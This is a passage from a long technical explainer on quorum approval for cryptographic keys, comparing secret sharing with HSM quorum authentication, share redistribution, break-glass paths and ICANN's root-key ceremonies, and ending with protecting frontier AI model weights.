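The last column matters as much as the others. In a Securosys policy, an operation with an empty rule has no conditions. If a company enters Rule R for using the key but leaves the "modify" rule empty, anyone with access to the HSM can replace Rule R. The "modify" rule should therefore be at least as strict as the rule for using the key.

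AWS administrators face a similar problem with the quorum for their own work. AWS tells them to raise the quorum for changing quorum settings if it is lower than the quorum for managing users. If two administrators could change the settings, they could lower the number required to create a user from three to two.

Services built on HSMs can offer more flexible rules. Anchorage Digital, a cryptocurrency custodian, has "sub-quorums". Anyone in the main quorum can approve an operation, but a certain number of approvals must come from a named subgroup. A quorum of three with a sub-quorum of one officer is Rule H. Fortanix, a key management company, lets customers set several quorum rules and require either all of them or any one. Requiring all of them could express Rule R.

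A person with two roles can cause the same problem with a hardware module as with shares. If E1's approval key is in both groups, the module may count her signature twice, so the company should test this on the actual device.

### What an attacker has to break

| Target | Shares, with the key reconstructed | HSM quorum authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | Stealing the shares of S1, E1 and E2 gives the attacker the key | Stealing their approval keys is enough to approve requests, but the attacker also needs access to the HSM |
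| Machine that handles the request | It can copy the key during reconstruction | It can send a false request or copy the decrypted result |
| Firmware | A flaw can leak a share from one holder's device, or the key from the combining machine | One flaw can bypass the rule or expose the key |
| Administrator | Whoever runs the dealer can keep the key | A powerful administrator may be able to change the rule or restore a backup elsewhere |
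| Vendor | A supplier of sharing software can leak shares or the key | The HSM's maker could sign firmware that ignores the rule |

A thief who obtains enough shares can combine them anywhere without anyone else knowing. Stolen approval keys only let the thief send requests to the HSM, which can log or delay them, or refuse them once someone blocks the key. This protection disappears if the thief can break the HSM itself.

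Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, uses a strict test for systems that require several approvals. No participant, dealer or trusted component may ever have enough material to authorise an operation alone. HSM quorum authentication fails because the device has the complete key. Shares also fail if a dealer creates them from a complete key, or if a machine reconstructs the key each time it is used. To pass, the holders must generate the key jointly, then sign or decrypt jointly without ever reconstructing the key.

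Porechna also notes that practical attacks exist on HSMs' programming interfaces. In one well-known kind, the attacker uses one legitimate command to export a valuable key encrypted, or "wrapped", under a second key, and another to decrypt the result with that second key. If the HSM allows both, the attacker gets the valuable key in plaintext. This is one reason to require a quorum to approve wrapping and to forbid any one key from both wrapping and decrypting.

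Other attacks exploit faults in the device. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, then researchers at the hardware wallet company Ledger, demonstrated a remote attack on a major vendor's HSM. They extracted its secrets without logging in and showed how to install a persistent backdoor in its firmware, neither of which an approval rule can prevent.

More recent findings mostly require physical or privileged access. In 2024, the security company NinjaLab showed how to recover a signing key by measuring electromagnetic emissions from certain Infineon chips. Affected products included YubiHSM 2 devices, which are small USB modules, running firmware older than version 2.4. Vulnerabilities published in December 2025 for Entrust's network-attached nShield appliances included ways to open the case without leaving visible evidence and to alter the firmware of the board that manages the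 chassis. These flaws were in the appliance around the cryptographic module, and the published descriptions do not include a way to extract a key. However, the flaws make it harder for an owner to tell after a break-in whether someone tampered with the appliance.

### Approval for one operation

When S1, E1 and E2 reconstruct the key to open the one file they agreed on, that key can also open every other file encrypted under it.

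An HSM can tie each approval to a particular request. In Securosys' *Smart Key Attributes*, approvers sign an approval for one specific use of the key, such as signing a particular payment. The policy can set a timelock, a minimum wait before the approved action takes effect, and a timeout, after which the request expires. A company can also tie approvals to requests without an HSM, as long as it avoids reconstructing the key. Joint decryption, for example, ties each approval to one ciphertext.

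Many HSM quorums are less specific: they start a session, and the application decides what to do with the key. Thales lets a company activate a role so that applications can keep using its keys without anyone presenting a PED key again. The quorum has to return after a reboot or power failure, although an optional setting can preserve the login through an outage of up to two hours. Entrust's standard card sets keep a key available as long as the last card of the quorum stays in the reader, while its "persistent" card sets can keep it available after everyone has removed their cards.

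Even a narrow approval cannot stop an application that receives the file key from keeping it and using it again, and joint decryption has the same limit.

### The Bybit theft

Entrust warns that its system can check whether a user is authorised to use a key, but not whether the message sent with it is accurate. In February 2025, attackers exploited the same gap at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which used a different kind of system.

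Bybit kept a large amount of ether in an account run by Safe, whose software requires a set number of owners to approve each transaction. The owners sign separately, and a program on the blockchain counts their signatures. Attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the website where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions.

On 21 February, the staff prepared what looked like a routine transfer. The website displayed the transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to their signing devices. The devices did not make the difference obvious, and enough people signed to approve it. The transaction replaced the program that controlled the account, and the attackers then took about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

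The signatures were genuine, and the account counted them correctly. Rule R would not have helped if the officer and the two executives had all relied on the same altered website, and neither would a higher threshold. Shares would not have helped either, since a false description can also mislead holders into releasing them.

A better defence is to have the approvers check the request in different ways. For example, the officer could decode it with separate software on a separate computer, and each approval device could show the important details in plain language before signing. The HSM can also check the request against a policy. A policy that allowed only transfers to known addresses would have rejected a transaction that changed the account's program. A timelock gives people time to notice a mistake, but this helps only if someone examines the request during the wait.

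### The dual-gate proposal

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, July 2026) proposes combining both designs. Each approver produces an ordinary signature and also contributes to a "seal" made from shared secrets. An HSM, or a program on a blockchain, carries out the operation only if both the signatures and the seal pass their checks.

During setup, the members jointly create two secret random numbers, k₁ and k₂, for each future operation. Each member holds shares of both numbers, so nobody knows either one. When someone requests an operation, a hash function turns its details into a number x. The seal is k₁x + k₂. Each member can calculate their part of the seal from their own shares, and the verifier combines the parts.

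The proposal's security analysis covers m-of-n rules, but the arithmetic also works with the matrix for Rule R. Suppose k₁ is 17 and is shared as before, k₂ is 9, and x is 6.

| Holder | Share of k₁ | Share of k₂ | Part of the seal, modulo 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5 | 2 | 5 × 6 + 2 = 1 |
| E1 | 16 | 10 | 16 × 6 + 10 = 13 |
| E2 | 20 | 13 | 20 × 6 + 13 = 9 |

With the usual coefficients, the verifier gets 1 + 2 × 13 − 9 = 18. This matches 17 × 6 + 9 = 111, which leaves a remainder of 18. The members use each pair of secrets only once, because two seals made with the same pair would reveal both secrets.

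If members store their shares separately from their signing keys, a thief who steals enough signing keys can pass the first gate but cannot produce the seal. This is an advantage over simply counting signatures. There is one exception, because members reveal their shares for an operation when they approve it. If enough members whose signing keys have been stolen approve an operation that never goes ahead, the thief can reuse those shares to approve something else.

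It is less clear that this protection needs secret sharing. In the version Porechna recommends, the verifier checks the revealed shares against commitments published during setup, which stops a thief who doesn't have the shares. For a simple headcount, the members could instead hold unrelated one-time secrets with published commitments, and the same check would stop the thief. Shared secrets could be more useful for confidential rules, such as a spending limit whose running total no single member can see. The proposal mentions such rules, but each would need its own analysis.

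### Is post-quantum migration only a key change?

Someone with a large quantum computer could forge most of today's digital signatures. In the United States, Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to move to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. This move is difficult for joint signing because changing the signature scheme usually requires new shares and a new protocol. For standard hash-based signatures, the holders would also have to compute the hash function jointly, which is very computationally demanding.

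Porechna argues that the dual-gate design lets an organisation migrate to a post-quantum signature scheme by rotating keys. Each member registers a new public key, and the shared secrets stay the same. Members can switch one at a time, but an approval that relies on even one old signature remains vulnerable to a quantum attack on that signature.

This claim is sound for the approval system because the system uses ordinary signatures, not because of the seal. A device that only counts signatures can migrate in the same way, as the later paper's comparison shows.

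The claim also leaves out the key that the approval gates protect. If an HSM signs with a master key, the approval gate may stay in place during a migration, but the company has to replace the key and the device's signing software, and recipients have to accept the new signatures. Porechna lists these changes in the September paper, along with changes to policies, records and connected systems.

The proposal has also had little practical testing. Its demonstration software uses Ed25519, a signature scheme that a quantum computer could break. Porechna leaves open which setup protocols are suitable and how to refresh the shares without interrupting approvals.

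The problem is easier for the five-person company if its key-encryption key is a 256-bit AES key, because known quantum attacks do not threaten such keys in practice, or perfectly secret shares at all. The company would mainly have to replace the approvers' signatures and any vulnerable encryption that protects the shares or requests in transit.

### Which design to use

An HSM is usually the better choice for a key that the company uses every week. The holders don't have to reassemble the key each time, and the device can log requests, limit each approval to one operation and stop when someone reports a problem. The company should choose a product that supports Rule R for the exact operation it needs, and protect the right to change that rule just as carefully. It also has to accept that a serious flaw in the device could bypass every approver.

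Shares suit a key that the company needs once a year, or one that must remain usable if a vendor goes out of business. The company should reconstruct the key on an offline machine that it can inspect and erase, and replace the key afterwards if it has any doubt about that machine. If the company needs the key often but does not want any single device to hold it, joint signing or decryption is a better fit, though it requires more complicated software.

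A company can also combine the two designs. If an HSM holds the key and people hold shares of a backup copy, an attacker can target whichever is weaker, so the backup needs a rule at least as strict as the HSM's. If the company instead splits each file key into two random parts, protects one with the HSM and divides the other into shares, an attacker has to defeat both. But the company loses the file if either part becomes unavailable, so this suits only files whose theft would be worse than their loss.

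## What happens when people leave or the rule changes?

When a holder leaves or the board adopts a different rule, the company needs new shares. A quorum could rebuild the key on one machine and share it again, but whoever controls that machine would then have the key. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, showed how any authorised set can issue new shares of the same key without rebuilding it. In this process, called redistribution, the new shares can follow a different rule and go to different people. One of their examples is an organisation that decides by majority and keeps gaining members, like the United Nations.

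### Moving from Rule R to Rule H

Suppose the board replaces Rule R (at least one officer and at least two executives) with Rule H (any three people, at least one of them an officer). S1, E1 and E2 hold the old shares 5, 16 and 20, with reconstruction coefficients 1, 2 and −1.

1. Each of them multiplies their share by their coefficient. This gives the contributions 5, 1 and 11, which add up to 17 modulo 31.
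2. Each shares their contribution under Rule H, as if it were a secret of its own. In Tassa's scheme, this takes a random quadratic with the contribution as its constant term. S1 chooses 5 + 2x + x², E1 chooses 1 + 3x + 4x² and E2 chooses 11 + 8x + 2x². Officers receive values of these quadratics and executives receive slopes.
3. Each new holder adds up the three pieces they receive.
4. The old holders erase their old shares and everything they used in the calculation.

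| New holder | From S1 | From E1 | From E2 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 8 | 8 | 21 | 6 |
| S2 | 13 | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| E1 | 8 | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| E2 | 10 | 4 | 24 | 7 |
| E3 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 21 |

The three quadratics add up to 17 + 13x + 7x², so the new shares are ordinary Tassa shares of 17, although nobody has seen the combined polynomial. S1, S2 and E1, a group that Rule R rejected, can now recover 17 from their shares (6, 9 and 24) by the method shown earlier for Tassa's scheme.

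In the original protocol, the new holders multiply by the coefficients, but the result is the same. Desmedt and Jajodia prove that the method works for Shamir's scheme and for Benaloh and Leichter's formulas, among others. RSA keys are harder to redistribute because the holders must not know the modulus for arithmetic on the private key. They have to use ordinary whole numbers instead, so the shares get longer with every redistribution.

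### Catching a false contribution

If E2 contributes 12 instead of 11, the new holders get consistent shares of 18. They might not notice until the key fails to decrypt a file, and by then everyone may have erased the old shares.

Desmedt and Jajodia suggested adding a method such as Feldman's, which lets holders check their shares against published values. Wong, Wang and Wing found in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* that this is not enough. With Feldman's method, the new holders can confirm that E2 shared some number correctly, but not that the number came from his old share. They therefore need two checks, which they can make with powers of 7 modulo 311, as in the signing example.

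- **The pieces:** E2 publishes 7 to the power of each coefficient of his quadratic, which gives 250, 105 and 49. S1 received the piece 21 from him, and 7²¹ is 265. The product 250 × 105 × 49 is also 265, so the piece is correct.
- **The contributions:** the published values for the three contributions are 13, 7 and 250. Their product is 47, which matches the company's public key. If E2 had contributed 12, his value would have been 195 and the product would have been 18.

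The second check works only if the new holders know the correct public key. In Wong and colleagues' protocol, designed for archives of medical and tax records, new servers learn this key from the old ones. If the old servers disagree, the new ones cannot tell which of them sent a false key, and a majority vote doesn't help because most of the group may be dishonest. The new servers have to start again with a different group of old servers, which can take up to 9 restarts for a 3-of-5 rule and up to 6,434 for an 8-of-15 rule.

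The company can avoid the restarts by keeping a trusted record of each holder's public value. E2's public value is 7²⁰ = 260 modulo 311. His coefficient is −1, so the value for his contribution must be 1 ÷ 260, which is 250 modulo 311. If it is anything else, the company knows that he is the cheat.

Wong and colleagues assume all the new holders are honest, and their protocol stops if any of them reports an error. The old holders should therefore keep their shares until every new holder has confirmed. Publishing a power of the key also gives up perfect secrecy, so a company that wants an AES key to withstand quantum computers needs a different kind of commitment.

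### Old shares still open the old key

Redistribution replaces the shares but doesn't change the key. Suppose E1 and E2 leave the company with copies of their old shares, 16 and 20, and S1 has kept his old share, 5. Together they can compute the key, 5 + 2 × 16 − 20 = 17, whatever rule the new shares follow. S2 could take S1's place, even without having taken part in the redistribution.

Desmedt and Jajodia show that it is enough for a blocking group to erase its old shares, meaning a group without which the others cannot satisfy the old rule. Under Rule R, that is both officers or any two executives. Once E1 and E2 have left with copies, E3 is the only executive whose share can still be reliably erased, so the company depends on both officers to erase theirs. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, it would depend on all three remaining holders. Those who erase their shares must also erase their working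 notes, since the constant term of S1's quadratic, for example, is his old share.

Someone holding both old and new shares cannot determine the key unless the old shares or the new shares are sufficient on their own. Wong and colleagues prove this for m-of-n rules. The vectors used to audit a matrix give a stronger result for the example. Even if the three executives keep all their old and new shares, every possible key remains equally likely. If the key and S1's contribution were both one higher, the executives could still have received the same slopes.

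If the same five people stay, old shares give nobody extra power after a move from Rule R to Rule H, because every group that satisfies R also satisfies H. After a move from H to R, S1, S2 and E1 could still use their old shares together, although the board no longer allows it.

Loosening an m-of-n rule can be even simpler. Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic-FROST*, note that giving everyone one extra share lowers the threshold by one. In the original 3-of-5 example, the company could publish the polynomial's value at 6, which is 0, as an extra share. Any two holders could then recover the key, and nobody could reliably withdraw the share once it was published.

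### Deletion, renewal or a new key

No holder can prove that they have deleted every copy of their share. A smart card that never releases its share can sign a statement that it has erased the share, which is good evidence if the share has never existed anywhere else. The statement does not rule out a copy that the dealer's computer made before loading the card.

Periodic renewal is meant to protect against a thief who steals shares one at a time. Cimatti and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the holders add a random polynomial with constant term zero, which changes the shares but not the secret. With the matrix for Rule R, they can add a list such as (0, 3, 6) to the dealer's list, (17, 5, 4). The officers' share rises by 3 to 8, and the executives' shares become 19, 29 and 8. Several holders contribute to the random list so that nobody knows all of it. A thief who stole S1's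 share before the renewal and E1's and E2's afterwards would compute 5 + 2 × 19 − 29 = 14 instead of the secret, 17.

The thief now has to steal enough shares between two renewals. But E1 and E2 left with shares from the same period, and those still work with an officer's share from that period. Renewal also needs a carefully chosen protocol. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007) extended renewal to general access structures in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, but they found two types of attack on renewal with zeros. They concluded that neither this technique nor resharing, as they studied them, was secure against an attacker who moves from one holder to another.

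Anything the company encrypts with a new key does not depend on the old shares. The protection of existing files depends on which key the company replaces.

| Measure | What it achieves | What former holders may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| A blocking group erases its old shares | The remaining old shares cannot recover the key | Recover it if someone kept a hidden copy |
| Periodic renewal | Shares stolen in different periods do not fit together | Recover the key with enough shares from one period |
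| New key-encryption key | The old key cannot unlock newly encrypted file keys | Unlock old copies of the encrypted file keys |
| New file key, with the file encrypted again | The old file key cannot open the new encrypted file | Open old copies of the encrypted file |

### Why rewrapping is cheap

An organisation that replaces its key-encryption key has to re-encrypt only the file keys, a step called rewrapping. Each encrypted file key takes up about 40 bytes, so the keys for 10,000 files take up about 400 kilobytes, however large the files are.

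Replacing only the key-encryption key takes little work because the files and their keys stay the same, but that is also its weakness. Suppose E1 copied an encrypted file key from a backup before she left. If she, E2 and an officer recover the old key-encryption key, they can decrypt that file key and use it to open any old copy of the file they have, as well as the current encrypted file if they can reach it.

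To protect the current file with a new key, the company has to encrypt the whole file again. This takes about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte per second, and every backup has to be re-encrypted too.

### When the public key has to stay the same

Replacing a key is harder when outsiders rely on it. Cimatti and colleagues give the example of a cryptocurrency wallet, whose owners would have to move their funds to a new address. They also note that if a fixed committee running a blockchain changed its public key, participants who had not updated their software would reject its blocks.

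Dynamic-FROST lets such a committee change its members and threshold while keeping the same public key. It combines FROST, the signing protocol described earlier, with CHURP, a protocol for handing a shared secret to a new committee. CHURP hides the secret in a polynomial with two variables, x and y. For a 3-of-5 rule, the polynomial has degree two in x and degree four in y, and any three holders can sign with their shares.

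During the handover, five members of the new committee each receive a different kind of share, and recovering the secret takes all five. The threshold rises because an attacker might control two members of each committee. The new committee then adds a random polynomial that leaves the secret unchanged, and its members return to ordinary shares. This works only if the attacker controls fewer than half of each committee, so the threshold minus one must be less than half the number of members, which allows a 3-of-5 rule but not a 4-of-5 rule.

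Cimatti and colleagues prove that the signatures remain unforgeable, but only for m-of-n rules. The company could use the matrix method to redistribute signing shares under Rule R and keep its public key of 47, but this would need a separate security proof. As with any redistribution, old members have to delete their shares, because otherwise enough of them could still sign under the same public key. The protocol relies on messages arriving within a known time. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) work on handovers without that assumption in *GoSSamer*.

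### Adding someone without changing the other shares

Evolving secret sharing leaves existing shares unchanged, so it cannot remove a holder or withdraw a group's access. It is useful for a growing network but is not enough for a company with departing executives. *Taming Adaptive Security and New Access Structures in Evolving Secret Sharing* adds protection against attackers who choose which holders to compromise as the group grows, including for weighted rules whose threshold can change.

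*Dynamic and Verifiable Hierarchical Secret Sharing* (Traverso, Demirel and Buchmann, 2017) extends Tassa's scheme for hierarchical rules so that the holders can admit or remove people, renew shares and change the rule without rebuilding the secret. *Hierarchical and Dynamic Threshold Paillier Cryptosystem Without Trusted Dealer* (Klinger, Wüller and colleagues, 2021) explains how an authorised set admits a new holder.

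Suppose S1, E1 and E2 admit a fourth executive, E4, under the new Rule H shares. E4's identity is 6, so her share should be the slope 13 + 14 × 6, which is 4 modulo 31. E1 and E2 can calculate it from their own slopes as −2 × 24 + 3 × 7 = −27, which is also 4 modulo 31. If E1 sent her part, −48, directly to E4, E4 could divide it by −2 and learn E1's share. To prevent this, the members first split their parts into random pieces, exchange some of the pieces and send E4 only the totals.

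S1 contributes nothing to this sum. The protocol requires an authorised set, but two executives could skip it and create a share for a third without asking an officer, much as an officer under Rule R can pass on the 5. Neither action lets a group recover a key that its shares did not already determine, but both give shares to people the board never approved.

### Who may change the rule

Any group that can rebuild the key can also share it again under any rule it likes. S1, E1 and E2 could issue new shares that let E1 rebuild the key alone. Shares cannot enforce a stricter rule for changing the rule than for using the key, so if the board wants one, the company has to rely on procedure. For instance, it could tell new holders to refuse shares that arrive without a signed board decision.

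An HSM with a separate "modify" rule can enforce the difference. Departures are also simpler, because E1 has no share to take with her and her private approval key is useless once the company removes the matching public key from the policy. The company still has to prevent anyone from restoring an old backup that lists her as an approver.

A reasonable minimum for any change is approval by a group that satisfies both the old rule and the new one, and a board decision that lists the holders and the minimal authorised sets. For a move between R and H in either direction, the group must include at least one officer and two executives. This prevents two officers and one executive from removing the requirement for a second executive on their own.

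**A departure.** Suppose E1 and E2 are leaving and E4 and E5 will replace them.

1. The board approves the new list while E1 and E2 are still available. Once they have gone, S1, S2 and E3 cannot satisfy Rule R, so they can neither use the key nor redistribute it.
2. The company creates a new key-encryption key and shares it among S1, S2, E3, E4 and E5. They check their shares and test the key on a harmless file.
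3. A quorum under the old rule unlocks the file keys, and the company rewraps them under the new key.
4. The remaining holders erase their old shares, and the company deletes the old encrypted file keys, including those in backups.
5. If a leaver could have copied an old encrypted file key, the company encrypts that file again under a new file key.

If only E1 leaves, S1, E2 and E3 can do all this after she has gone.

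**A promotion.** Suppose E3 becomes an officer. E3 cannot simply receive the officers' number as well, because E3 and one other executive could then use the key, as when E1 was acting officer. The board should first appoint another executive, or E1 and E2 could each block every request. The company then creates a new key and issues one share for each person's current role. An officer, E1 and E2 should approve the change, so that E3 does not vote on the promotion.

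If the rule changes, redistribution is enough when the same people stay and the new rule still allows every group the old one allowed. Otherwise, the company should create a new key and follow steps 2 to 5 above. In both cases, it should record which version of the rule is current and check that record before restoring any backup.

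## What if the quorum cannot be assembled?

In autumn 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers, held an online election for seven board posts but could not decrypt the result. Each of the three members of its election committee held part of the decryption key, and the voting system, Helios, needed all three parts. IACR (2025) announced on 21 November that two members had supplied theirs but the third had irretrievably lost his.

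The association cancelled the election and started a new one with the same candidates. The member who had lost his key resigned as a trustee, and the association promised a written procedure for the new trustee and the other two to follow. It also decided that any two of the three would be enough in future.

The original rule was meant to stop any two trustees from reading individual votes or learning the outcome by themselves. Two-of-three gives up that protection, as readers pointed out in the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). One suggested three-of-five, which would keep that protection and still allow for lost keys.

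The association could at least ask its members to vote again, but a company that loses the key to its only copy of a file cannot recover the file.

### Who can stop the key from working

A company loses access to its key when every member of a blocking set is absent, because the people who remain cannot satisfy the approval rule. Blocking sets also matter when the company retires old shares. When all three trustees had to take part, each of them was a blocking set. Under Rule R (at least one officer and at least two executives), the smallest blocking sets are both officers or any two executives. Under Rule H (any three people, at least one of them an officer), they are both officers or any three people who don't include both officers.

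The company can find these sets from the list of largest forbidden groups that it used to audit its matrix. The people outside each group on the list form a smallest blocking set. For example, the three executives together cannot use the key, so the two people outside that group, S1 and S2, can together block its use.

Suppose each person is reachable on a given day with probability 0.9. The chance of reaching at least one officer is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance of reaching at least two executives is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. Multiplying the two gives 0.962, so the company would be unable to use the key on about 14 days a year.

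The same calculation gives the risk of compromise. If an attacker has a 0.05 chance of obtaining any one person's share or cooperation, the chance of obtaining at least one officer's is 0.0975 and the chance of obtaining at least two executives' is 0.00725. The chance of obtaining both is the product, about 0.0007.

| Rule | Chance that a quorum is reachable | Chance that an attacker obtains a quorum |
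|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.729 | 0.0001 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.972 | 0.0073 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.0012 |
| Rule H | 0.984 | 0.0010 |
| Rule R | 0.962 | 0.0007 |

Rule R is safer than a plain 3-of-5 rule but leaves the company without a quorum more than four times as often. Absent executives are the main reason, since the chance that two or more are away is 0.028, compared with 0.01 that both officers are. A fourth executive would raise availability to 0.986 but double the risk of compromise to 0.0014. A third officer would raise availability only to 0.971.

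These figures assume that absences and attacks are independent, which is seldom true. If E1 and E2 always travel together, so that the company can reach either both or neither, the availability of Rule R falls from 0.962 to 0.891. Attacks can be linked too. If all five people's computers take updates from one management system, and an attacker has a 0.01 chance of taking it over, the risk of compromise rises to 0.0107 for Rule R and 0.0111 for the 3-of-5 rule, so the choice between them hardly matters.

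A lost share may never be recovered, unlike one whose holder is only travelling. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of losing their share before the company next checks, a 3-of-3 rule has a 5.9 per cent chance of permanent lockout. Under Rule R the chance is 0.16 per cent, as long as the company replaces lost shares after every check.

### What a break-glass path adds to the rule

A company may want a break-glass path, an emergency route to the key that does not need the normal quorum. The real rule is then "normal quorum OR emergency path". If the path is a copy of the key in a sealed envelope, anyone who can get to the envelope becomes a seventh minimal authorised set, in addition to Rule R's six.

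Suppose the chance that someone steals or secretly copies the sealed key is 0.01. The key stays safe only if both routes stay secure, so the total risk is 1 − 0.9993 × 0.99 = 0.0107, about fifteen times the risk under Rule R alone. Making the normal rule stricter would not help much, because almost all of the risk comes from the envelope.

The envelope also weakens the executives' veto, because someone can open it just as easily when two executives have refused a request as when nobody can reach them. The board therefore has to define an emergency, and say who declares one, before it seals the envelope.

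Other emergency paths add much less risk. The next table uses the same figures for people. For each sealed item and for the outside escrow agent, it uses an assumed 0.01 chance of compromise and 0.9 chance of being reachable.

| Emergency path added to Rule R | Chance that some route is usable | Total risk of compromise | Risk compared with Rule R alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.962 | 0.0007 | 1 |
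| One sealed key | 0.996 | 0.0107 | 15 |
| One sealed key, with a delay that stops nine thefts in ten | 0.996, after the delay | 0.0017 | 2.4 |
| Escrow agent AND the board's chair | 0.993 | 0.0012 | 1.7 |
| Any two of three sealed cards | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 1.4 |
| Any five of seven separate recovery holders | 0.999 | 0.0007 | 1.01 |

The three sealed cards protect against both theft and loss better than the single envelope. Each card holds one share of the key under a 2-of-3 scheme, so a thief needs two cards and the company can lose one. This works only if the cards are kept in different places, because cards in one safe can be stolen or lost together.

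A delay with notice gives people a chance to object before the emergency path opens. An envelope cannot enforce the wait, so this usually requires a device with a timelock, as in some forms of HSM quorum authentication. The notice should go to several people through a channel that the requester does not control. A three-day wait is reasonable for a lost share, but could be disastrous if the company needs the key within the hour.

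An outside escrow agent, such as a law firm or a bank, is useful if a fire or an accident affects the whole company. But an agent with a complete copy of the key can use it without anyone's approval, and may have to surrender it to a court. The company could instead split the key into two random parts, one for the agent and one for the board's chair. The agent also needs a reliable way to check requests, because a caller claiming an emergency may be an impostor.

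A separate recovery quorum adds the least risk, but the company has to find seven more people who will keep a card safe for years and may never use it. None of the five regular holders should be among them, because if E1 and E2 were also recovery holders, one accident could remove them from both quorums.

Some cloud providers offer multi-party approval, in which a named team votes on a sensitive request, such as access to a backup, and the provider's software carries it out after enough votes. The company has no cards to look after, but in an emergency it depends on the provider's software and staff, and on the login system. If the approvers sign in through the same company accounts as everyone else, an attack that locks out the staff also locks out the approvers. The company should give approvers separate accounts and check whether the service can require an officer's approval or only count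 the number of approvals.

### How ICANN guards the root key

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has had a recovery quorum alongside its everyday one since 2010. ICANN manages the key at the top of DNSSEC, the system of signatures that lets devices check whether domain-name data is authentic. According to ICANN's *Inside the Room*, staff and independent experts typically meet four times a year to sign a second key with this root key. The second key then signs the data.

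IANA, the part of ICANN that does this work, divides the outside experts into two groups. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, cryptographic officers attend one or two ceremonies a year and help activate the HSM that stores the root key. Recovery key share holders keep smart cards that can decrypt a backup of the root key after a catastrophe.

IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) named seven officers for each of two sites. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, which lists past and present members, numbers the seats the same way, with titles such as officer 7-East and recovery key share holder 7. That makes 14 seats for officers and seven for recovery holders. The list also names backups. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) reports that ICANN appointed eight new representatives in November 2025.

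Under the original design, three of a site's seven officers could activate the HSM, but restoring the backup took five of the seven recovery holders. Using the company's assumed probabilities, an attacker would have a 0.0038 chance of compromising three of the seven officers and a 0.000006 chance of compromising five of the seven recovery holders. The real risks are different, because the attacker would also have to get into a guarded building or find the encrypted backup. Still, the comparison shows that an emergency path can be much harder to abuse than the normal one, although a sealed envelope is much easier to abuse.

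Each officer holds the key to a safe deposit box at one of the sites, not a share of the root key. The boxes contain the smart cards for the HSM. If an officer loses a box key, a locksmith can open the box, but nobody can recover a lost share in this way.

ICANN also leaves itself time to recover from a failed meeting. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) records that the ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, on 30 April produced the signatures for July to September. If too few officers had turned up, ICANN could have used the reserve day on 1 May and would still have had two months to arrange another meeting. Foley (2026) announced in March that the August ceremony in El Segundo, California, would also have a reserve day.

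The April meeting also prepared for a different emergency. ICANN is replacing the root key itself, and LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, tells network operators to prepare for the final date in October 2026. The April signing logs include one set of signatures for continuing the change and others for backing out. If something goes wrong, ICANN can use signatures that a normal quorum has already approved. A company can sometimes do the same, for instance by having S1, E1 and E2 approve a fallback before a risky change, while they are all in the room.

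### Testing a path without weakening it

Regular ceremonies also show whether the everyday arrangements work. ICANN broadcasts them and publishes the scripts, logs and camera footage. The officer in the LACNIC account had attended for two years before seeing a ceremony with no exceptions to the script, so small problems are evidently common even with this much preparation. Recovery holders have less practice. One kept the same seat from 2010 to 2024, and a card could fail unnoticed in that time.

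The company can check each share without assembling a quorum, but the obvious test, asking a holder to raise a number to the power of his share, can make him take part in a real decryption without knowing it. In the joint decryption example, S1's share is 5 and the modulus is 311. If a tester sends him 195, he returns 146. But 195 is the first half of the encrypted file key, so 146 is S1's part of the decryption.

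It is safer for S1 to sign a dated message marked as a test, using his share as the private key for an ordinary Schnorr signature:

1. S1 chooses a fresh nonce, 4, and publishes 7⁴ = 224.
2. The hash of the message, the commitment and his public value gives a challenge, say 3.
3. S1 responds with 4 + 3 × 5 = 19.
4. The tester knows S1's public value, 7⁵ = 13, and checks that 7¹⁹ equals 224 × 13³. Both are 126 modulo 311.

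The signature proves that S1's share still works, and nobody can use the signature to decrypt anything. If the holders share an AES key instead, each card can hash its share, compare the result with a hash recorded at setup, and report only whether the two match.

The company needs a full rehearsal with a dummy key that protects only a harmless file, because a share check does not test whether anyone can find the safe, reach the escrow agent or follow the instructions under pressure. The rehearsal should use the same safes, call lists and software as the real key. It should include requests that ought to fail, such as one from three executives without an officer. If the emergency path has a delay, someone should object during the wait and confirm that the request stops.

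The company can also rehearse with a real key it has just retired. Once it has moved every file to new keys and deleted the old encrypted copies, the recovery holders can rebuild the retired key from their actual cards. This is the most realistic test, but it exposes the old key to everyone involved, so the company has to be sure no old backup still depends on it. If a rehearsal opens an envelope containing a current key, the company should replace that key and seal the new one, even if every witness is certain nobody copied it.

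## What can a key quorum control at a frontier AI developer?

Suppose the company with Rule R (at least one officer and at least two executives) builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and wants to protect one model's weights. The main reason, given in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is that a thief with the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. Requiring a quorum to use the decryption key can prevent this only while the weights are encrypted.

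### Where the weights need a key

Weights start out unencrypted in the memory of the machines that train the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, notes that an unencrypted copy normally remains in the developer's storage until the model is ready for encryption. The developer can destroy this copy after encrypting the weights, or train the model inside protected hardware so that no unencrypted copy exists outside it.

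| Stage | State of the weights | Does this stage need the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Unencrypted | No, so the quorum has no control yet |
| Storage | Encrypted | Only to read the weights |
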